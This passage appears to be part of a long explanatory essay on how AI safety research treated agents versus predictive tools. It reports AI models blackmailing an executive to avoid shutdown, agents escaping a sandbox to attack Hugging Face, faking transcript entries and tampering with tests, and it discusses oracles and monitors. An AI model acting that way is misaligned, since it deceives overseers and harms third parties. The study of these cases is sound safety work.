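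RL agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to understand that keys are only a means of opening chests. Finally, people could read a language agent's goals and plans and stop it if they saw something alarming.

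To show how much this might matter, they started from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that people would lose control of AGI. It multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on those before it: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly (0.4), that some systems encounter inputs that make them seek power (0.65), that this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95):

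0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents reduced the first and third numbers "very substantially" and the second moderately. If "very substantially" means by a factor of ten and "moderately" means by half, the product falls to 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. If "very substantially" means by half and "moderately" means by a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%. These two readings give results that differ almost fortyfold, so the calculation is best taken as an illustration.

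The argument relies on the underlying model having no aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this was reasonable because the model would not know that its answers were driving an agent, and because its parameters would stay fixed while the agent ran. A secret plan would have to go into the agent's memory, where anyone could read it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers would train some models to be agents, which would in effect tell those models their role. Kirk-Giannini replied that by "language agent" they did not mean an RLHF-trained model acting on its own.

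That reply keeps the definition intact but weakens the forecast, because the lower risk estimates also assumed that developers would mostly use the safer design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had themselves warned that investment would shift to RL agents if language agents performed worse. Companies ended up combining the two.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of what it called reasoning models. Before it answers, o1 works through the problem in writing, in what is called a chain of thought. OpenAI used RL to make this reasoning more productive. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

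OpenAI published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published many more in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, the researchers took a base model and gave it no examples of good reasoning. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program rewarded those whose final result was correct and whose layout followed the required format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

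A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is an answer's reward, and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the others. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME during training. It also began to write longer answers and go back over its steps, although nobody had shown it how.

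RLHF had already scored whole responses by how much people would like them, but here the reward depends on whether the response succeeds. The model loses no reward for a dead end if it notices and recovers, so training favours persistence and checking. The same method extends to tasks with tools. A model can write code, run it, read the error message and try again many times before a program tests the result and issues a reward. Chan and colleagues listed this kind of long-term planning among the characteristics of agency. It is now in the model itself, so removing the scaffold no longer removes all of it.

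Checkable rewards also bring back the Lego problem. A coding agent may be told in plain English to fix a bug, but it is often rewarded when the tests pass, so it may also earn the reward by tampering with the tests. Impossible tasks are especially risky under DeepSeek's formula. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt passes the check by cheating, it gets an advantage of 2.65, which is more than an honest success gets when two of the eight attempts succeed.

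The return of RL pleased researchers who had never lost faith in it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that a new generation of agents would acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. Silver was a leading developer of AlphaGo, and Sutton developed several of RL's basic algorithms. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide the history of AI into three eras: simulation, which included AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience.

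The essay charts attention to RL over time. The curve rises with the Atari agent and AlphaGo, falls when GPT-3 and ChatGPT arrive, and climbs again with systems that prove theorems or operate a computer. Silver and Sutton present it as a sketch. The vertical axis suggests what share of AI researchers' effort and computing went into RL, but the curve is not based on data, and both men have spent their careers on RL. It also covers AI research in general, not safety research specifically. Still, the second rise fits the timing of the o1 and DeepSeek-R1 releases.

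### How long agents can work

The usual measure of growing autonomy comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI agents. They fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 60 minutes, with an illustrative β of 0.6 and logarithms to base 2. The agent then completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

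| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated doubling times of around four months.

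An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean it can take over half a day of somebody's job. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter, about 12 minutes for the invented agent above. The tasks are also tidier than most work because METR needs to score them. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. The horizon shows that agents can pursue a goal for much longer than in 2023, but it does not measure which goals they pursue when nobody is checking.

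### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what agents do when their instructions conflict with their situation. The researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that has a different goal. It also reads that he is having an affair, and it has no instructions to act on either piece of information.

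Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor or cancelled an emergency call that would have saved the executive's life. In variations of the story, either a conflict between the company's plans and the model's goal or the threat of replacement could be enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour.

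Critics could object that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this. The emails left the model few options besides failure and harm, and placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that a reader would expect a connection. A model that has learned from fiction might produce blackmail because it seems to fit the story, as GPT-3 would have written the smuggler's arrest. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only continuing a story, though a model's account of what it believes is weak evidence about what produced its behaviour.

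Even if the model was role-playing, the email would still reach the executive. The rates, however, are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints that statement and a passage in which Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error.

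### Agents in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August.

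According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments did not take part. Those that used the board usually had a task that could not be solved, which the benchmark's makers had not intended. They wanted a general way to get a passing score, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents did not need the attack even to cheat.

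OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) looks at the causes of the attack. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on reasoning tried increasingly risky strategies. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the internal model behind most of the attack. During one RL run, complex forms of cheating had become more common and training had reinforced them, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the attack. The report reprints the picture of the CoastRunners boat going in circles as an early case of the same problem.

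Some of this resembles instrumental convergence. Agents that were stuck on their own tasks began to collect access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. But they were trying to pass a test, which is a very different goal from that of a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips. Some agents left the board because they considered the activity unethical, and others argued against particular steps.

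The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI ran the agents without many of the safeguards in its public products. In a later evaluation, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software used in those products. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which made errors, to read most of the transcripts. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the claim about reinforced cheating depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

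The incident supports one part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. The agents reasoned in more or less readable English, and OpenAI found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been switched on. But a written record helps only as long as the agent can't alter it, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had faked, all on a small scale, because they expected the scorer to read them.

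The rest of the argument holds up less well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that an agent that understands its instructions will follow them, but these agents often understood their instructions and did something else. One noted that its task was to attack a test target and that Hugging Face was not part of it. It hesitated, received a "GO" message from another agent, and carried on as if someone had authorised it. The Lego agent of 2017 did the wrong thing without knowing what its designers meant, whereas these agents knew but had been rewarded in training for something else.

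In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. Soon afterwards, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained in a Wall Street Journal interview that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead on tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

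In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators gave a personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. It is clearer that after July 2026, nobody could credibly claim that agents misbehaved only in contrived scenarios.

### From chatbots to training runs

Researchers had begun to change their priorities before the incidents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, February 2025) documented 67 agents and what their developers had disclosed about them. Most developers described what their agents could do, but fewer than one in five had published a formal safety policy, and fewer than one in ten reported an external safety evaluation. A new edition a year later covered 30 prominent agents and found that most still had no published results from internal safety tests.

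The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, also singled out agents, because people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake does harm. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a non-agentic alternative. Most other researchers who worried about agents worked on testing and restraining them, partly because companies were going to sell them anyway.

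Testing had to change because the older methods suited chatbots. An evaluator could test a chatbot by sending it a harmful request and recording whether it refused, but an agent may behave well for a hundred steps and badly on the next. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a long-running model that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

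The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so evaluating products before launch would not have prevented it. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were now emerging during development. METR called for independent investigations that could establish, among other things, whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

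On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured framework that should lead to a convincing and defensible argument that a system is safe. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that safety arguments are harder to make for AI models, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

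Many of the guidelines respond directly to what went wrong in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several: developers should remove flawed tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, store transcripts where agents cannot alter them, and use a monitor that automatically pauses a run. They should also keep the automatic graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. Otherwise, training could teach the model to hide its intentions from the graders while still cheating, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

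The September guidelines covered only RL training, not the use of finished models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had by 18 November introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, and considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledged that this slowed its releases. OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may review these decisions, while the AI Security Institute says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

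## How large were these shifts, counted in papers and people?

The history so far rests largely on influential papers, company reports and people's recollections. A few famous papers can change what researchers talk about while most of them keep working on their old subjects, so counts of papers are a useful check. Several groups have made such counts since 2020, but only one sorted its texts in a way that comes close to separating agents from tools.

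### Sorting texts by their vocabulary

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected papers from the preprint server arXiv and posts from the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical safety questions. They wanted to see what groups would emerge if nobody decided on the categories beforehand:

1. SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, turned each title and abstract into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
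2. An algorithm called k-means divided the vectors into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
3. The researchers compared different values of k and settled on five.
4. They skimmed the texts in each cluster, looked at who wrote most of them, and gave the cluster a name.

The third step needs some judgement. The algorithm is designed to minimise the total squared distance between texts and their centres, but this total keeps falling as k rises. Suppose four texts lie at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line. The total is 65 with one centre, 1 with two and 0.5 with three. Two is the sensible choice because a third centre reduces the total by only 0.5. With real texts, the point where the total stops falling sharply is usually less obvious.

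| Cluster | Texts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and formal theory for present and future systems |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and keeping AI from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, typically language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by RL |
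| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |

By this measure, tools and agents received almost equal attention. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the paper reports 2,845 texts for its two sources, so small differences between clusters mean little.

The clusters also probably don't separate agents from tools as such. The paper's word clouds label the agent cluster "reinforcement learning" and the tool cluster "language modeling", so the algorithm may only have grouped texts by training method and vocabulary. Much of the theory about agents is in neither cluster. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), which adopts the same five clusters, puts formal theories of agency and decision-making in the foundations cluster. Work on agents makes up between 18% and nearly half of the texts, depending on how much of that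 cluster is included.

Kirchner and colleagues charted each cluster's growth by year but gave no yearly figures. They say the field grew quickly between 2012 and 2022, with several subfields emerging in parallel. The foundations cluster contains most of the early work and remained largely disconnected from the two more applied clusters. Different people dominated each cluster, though Stuart Armstrong published prolifically in all five. This looks more like separate groups growing side by side than one group moving from subject to subject. But the collection ended in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, so it misses most of the growth in language-model research.

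### A drop that was not real

The first version of the data showed a drop in arXiv papers after 2020, the year of GPT-3, which could easily be read as a turning point. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, a summary of the project, attributes the drop to the data's sources, mostly reading lists that other people had compiled in 2020 or earlier and not updated.

To fix this, the team trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers they cite, ran it on arXiv's AI category, and added the papers that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the drop became a rapid rise. The original clusters still occupied distinct regions of a map with the new papers added. The team did not rerun k-means, and acknowledged that doing so might change the clusters slightly.

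The team started from a database that showed a similar drop. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* gathered research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They aimed for full coverage only of formal papers from 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 in all. Technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. With other organisations included, the fall was only from 92 to 82, and with blog posts and other web content added as well, the number rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation and advised against strong conclusions. They sorted research only into technical work and "meta" work such as forecasting and governance, so the database cannot show whether interest in agents rose or fell.

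### Conference papers and the wider literature

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has published much larger counts. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023 and reports growth of 312% over that period. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in both counts, because the rest of AI was also growing quickly.

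These articles are mostly about a different field from the one Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued about. The prominent clusters in the earlier count were on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and inputs unlike the training data. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems work as intended with few side effects. It ordinarily excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably be excluded as a research agenda, and the essay "Simulators" would probably be excluded because it mainly reframes a problem. ETO does not divide safety articles by whether they concern agents.

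*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a narrower count. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 on by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, including 9 in 2019, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. The 2026 count had already reached 999, or 8.3% of accepted papers, before NeurIPS took place. The largest increase in share therefore came after ChatGPT, well after AlphaGo and GPT-3.

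The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. It assigned 657 papers to interpretability, 457 to alignment training and 286 to red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It assigned 45 to multi-agent safety and 27 to agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they decide. Papers on language-model agents could fall under almost any of the 17 subdomains.

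*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The paper attributes these changes to the move towards large language models, since red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models.

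The two conference counts differ on interpretability. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness only in 2023, whereas in *Whose Safety?* it already made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. One likely reason is that the first count puts explainable AI in a separate class outside safety. The early years also contain so few papers that reclassifying ten could reverse the ranking.

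### AI research as a whole

Safety researchers may only have followed a shift in AI research as a whole. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers by topic at major AI conferences. "Large language models" overtook "reinforcement learning" as the most common topic only in 2024, and reached about 1,296 papers in 2025. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

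RL therefore remained the leading topic for about four years after GPT-3. The papers published at these conferences don't match Silver and Sutton's curve, in which attention to RL falls when GPT-3 and ChatGPT arrive. The curve may still describe how excited people were or where companies spent their computing budgets.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also shows growth on both sides. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers published more than 130,000 articles on language models and about 23,000 on autonomy. Research on language models grew by 886%, and research on autonomy grew by 165%. Autonomy is a poor substitute for agency here because the category includes self-driving cars, and Bosch, BMW and Honda are among the companies that publish the most in it.

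### Company laboratories and research agendas

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. The version that Stein-Perlman shared on LessWrong sorts 80 papers into nine safety approaches, but the website of IAPS, the think tank that published the review, gives a total of 61. Both totals are small enough that a single team's output could change each approach's share.

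*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 papers on generative AI that companies and universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Work on alignment and testing grew fast at the companies, but research on the safety of agents was "notably absent". By March 2025, OpenAI had already released o1 and METR was timing agents on hour-long tasks. Companies may have been slow to study agents, or may have studied them without publishing the results.

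The yearly *Shallow Review* groups work by research agenda, a loose cluster of papers and people with similar aims or methods. According to its *Methodology*, the same work can appear under several agendas, so one cannot add up the counts to calculate shares. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 papers on evaluating autonomy, meaning a model's ability to complete long tasks by itself, and 34 on evaluating capabilities more generally. It also matches agendas to the classic problems of safety theory, listing 24 that could address the difficulty of specifying human values but only six that could address the problem of agents that resist shutdown or modification.

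The table below shows what the main counts can add to a comparison. None has a separate category for systems designed to stay non-agentic, such as oracles or Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI.

| Period | Measure | Finding on agents | Finding on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2022 | Texts per cluster (Kirchner and colleagues) | 567, mostly on RL | 593, with other tools |
| 2016–2020 | Papers from safety organisations (Riedel and Deibel) | No figure | No figure |
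| 2018–2023 | Safety articles, broadly defined (ETO) | No figure | No figure |
| 2019–2026 | Safety papers at three conferences (*How much of ML research is about AI safety*) | 27 on agent foundations, 45 on multi-agent safety | No figure |
| 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers (*Whose Safety?*) | Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% | No figure |
| To 2025 | Topics in all AI research (*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*) | RL was the top topic until 2024 | About 1,296 papers in 2025 |

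### What the counts miss

A paper about a language model can also be about an agent. Anthropic's blackmail experiments are an example, but a program that sorts papers by vocabulary would probably group them with other work on language models. In 2024, *Ten Hard Problems* still listed language-model alignment and scalable oversight under non-agentic systems. If applied today, that scheme would put research on the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the same category.

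The field also has no settled name. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* lists trustworthy, responsible, beneficial, friendly and ethical AI among the terms in use, so the number of papers found by a keyword search can grow just because authors have adopted a new term.

Conference counts also leave out forum posts, workshop papers and company reports, which affects some subjects much more than others. Most of the foundations research in Kirchner and colleagues' collection appeared on the Alignment Forum, so its tiny share of conference papers understates its size. AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, has only nine papers in the conference count. The investigations of the Hugging Face attack came out as company and METR reports. Nobody outside the laboratories can count their unpublished work.

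Even a complete count of papers would give a short note the same weight as a year-long project. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* warns that such a measurement can be accurate and still have a doubtful connection to what one wants to know.

### Did researchers switch or did new ones arrive?

The number of agent foundations papers may have hardly changed, even though the field's share fell sharply. The 2020 shares in *Whose Safety?* exactly match a total of 34 safety papers, with 6 on agent foundations and 19 on interpretability. If the total for 2025 was near the 744 in the other conference count, agent foundations' 0.6% would be four or five papers and interpretability's 32.5% would be about 240. On these rough assumptions, agent foundations stayed about the same size and interpretability grew more than tenfold, although both lost share. The two counts don't cover exactly the same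 literature, so these numbers are only illustrative.

The counts of people and organisations also suggest that most of the growth came from outside the groups that had debated oracles and paperclip maximisers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had a connection to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did. Many of the newcomers had presumably never worked on RL agents. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and full-time staff and separates technical from non-technical work, but it doesn't separate work on agents from work on other systems. None of these counts follows individual researchers over time, so they can't show how many changed their minds.

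The evidence for the years around AlphaGo is thin. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found growth from 2016 and a significant portion of papers on safe RL, with "agent" and "explore" among the most distinctive terms. These findings fit the idea that the game-playing successes encouraged experiments on agents, but they don't show that these experiments displaced work on another subject.

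The usual story that the field swung from one focus to another therefore describes shares of research and topics of discussion better than the amount of work. Language-model research grew enormously after 2022, but it mostly added to work on older subjects rather than replacing it. The return to agents after 2023 is the hardest shift to measure because the same models now serve as chatbots and as agents, and the main counts don't separate the two uses.

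## How could a system that only predicts still steer the world?

The case that non-agentic systems are safer than agents assumes that a predictor doesn't affect the world. Critics doubt this for several reasons. A forecast can change the event it predicts. Training might produce a goal-seeking process inside a model that was only meant to predict. A predictor that continues a dangerous agent's text may reproduce that agent's aims, and anyone who has a predictor can connect it to code that takes actions. Some of these objections rest on proofs, while others are guesses about systems that nobody has built.

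### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the predicted event. In an example from *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026), the US Federal Reserve predicts a recession and businesses respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. Other forecasts make the predicted event less likely, and Levmore thinks it is often hard to know which effect to expect.

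Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If it is above 50%, many of them withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are therefore both accurate. Counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, their expected squared errors are:

- Forecast of 0.20: 0.20 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.80 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.16
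- Forecast of 0.95: 0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

A system that minimises its error and accounts for its own influence will publish a 95% chance of failure and probably ruin the bank. It doesn't need a goal involving banks or money to do this, because a near-certain event is easier to predict than a doubtful one. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a similar forecasting system, which its makers set up to be accurate but which ends up interfering with the world.

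The system's track record would not show that it was influencing outcomes. If it published a 95% chance of a run for each of a hundred such banks, about 95 of them would suffer runs. Its forecasts would look excellent because they were well *calibrated*, meaning they matched how often runs occurred. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests on outcomes it has shaped and still have the highest possible expected error. We can therefore learn very little from good calibration about which of several possible outcomes a predictor has helped bring about.

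Statisticians normally keep forecasters honest with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it believes. Squared error and the logarithmic penalty used in language-model training are both proper scoring rules. The guarantee depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the predicted event, an assumption that John McCarthy stated in 1956 and that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes.

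In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that can affect the event they predict. Such a forecast is accurate if it matches the event's probability once the forecast is public. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with only one accurate forecast in which an inaccurate one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

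For example, suppose depositors at a second bank react more gradually, and the chance of a run is 24% plus a fifth of the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 30%, since 0.24 + 0.30/5 = 0.30, and its expected squared error is 0.210. A forecast of 23% is inaccurate, because it leads to a run about 29% of the time, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.207. The lower forecast calms depositors a little, which makes the bank slightly easier to predict.

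Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations used toy models with linear influence, so this figure is only a first estimate of how far off such forecasts could be.

A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they want. But the rule will penalise equal mistakes very unequally. If a one-point change in the forecast can move the true probability by one point, and the permitted inaccuracy is 0.01, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof penalises a small mistake near 2/3 more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They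 proved that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no rule can provide the guarantee for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for two outcomes and particular kinds of influence.

### Does training reward influence?

These proofs are about a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when it maximises its score. Much ordinary training gives a model no incentive to do that.

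Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast for many banks like the first one, records how often runs follow, and adjusts the next forecast to match. If it starts at 30%, runs follow 20% of the time, so it moves to 20% and stays there. If it starts at 60%, it moves to 95% and stays there. The starting point determines where the forecast settles, regardless of the lower error at 95%. Perdomo and colleagues, who began the study of performative prediction in 2020, call a forecast that settles in this way performatively stable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such forecasts are accurate, and they suggest that a model trained this way could be safer because it doesn't choose among accurate forecasts to serve any purpose.

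A forecaster can do damage even if it has no goal of influencing the world. Suppose a hospital pharmacist orders exactly the number of vials a forecaster predicts, and leftover vials expire each month. The forecast is 430. In months when doctors need more, they can only use 430, and in other months they use fewer, so recorded use averages about 418. If the hospital retrains the forecaster on those records, its next forecast is 418, and after another retraining it is about 411. With each lower forecast, the hospital runs short more often.

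In "Simulators", janus claimed that a language model has no reason to manipulate anyone, because it is trained on an archive it has never influenced. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out a gap in this argument: training rewarded neither considering such influence nor ignoring it. Training therefore doesn't settle what the model will do when someone asks about a future in which people have read its answer. The archive does include people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and the model might learn to do the same. If it then looked for forecasts that would remain true after publication, it might favour ones that lead to very stable worlds. Such worlds need not be good, and could include ones where people have died, because living people are harder to predict.

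According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope answers this sort of worry by arguing that machine-learning systems predict without wanting to predict well in the long run, much as people see without organising their lives around seeing well. This is persuasive for a model trained once on old text, but much less so for a forecaster that developers train by RL on current events. People would read its forecasts before the events that determine its reward, so training would reinforce any influence the forecasts had that made those events easier to predict.

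The mathematics is therefore much more certain than the claim that a real predictor would behave this way, which depends on how its developers train it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of work on performative prediction, cites studies on subjects including competition between mortgage lenders and people who work alongside a model. Such studies can show that predictions change outcomes, but a separate experiment would have to show that a model selects its predictions because they change outcomes.

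### An oracle that earns its reward only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive altogether. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. The answer stays hidden for good, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
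3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o.

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle, including that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its keepers to release it. Giving that answer would gain the oracle nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

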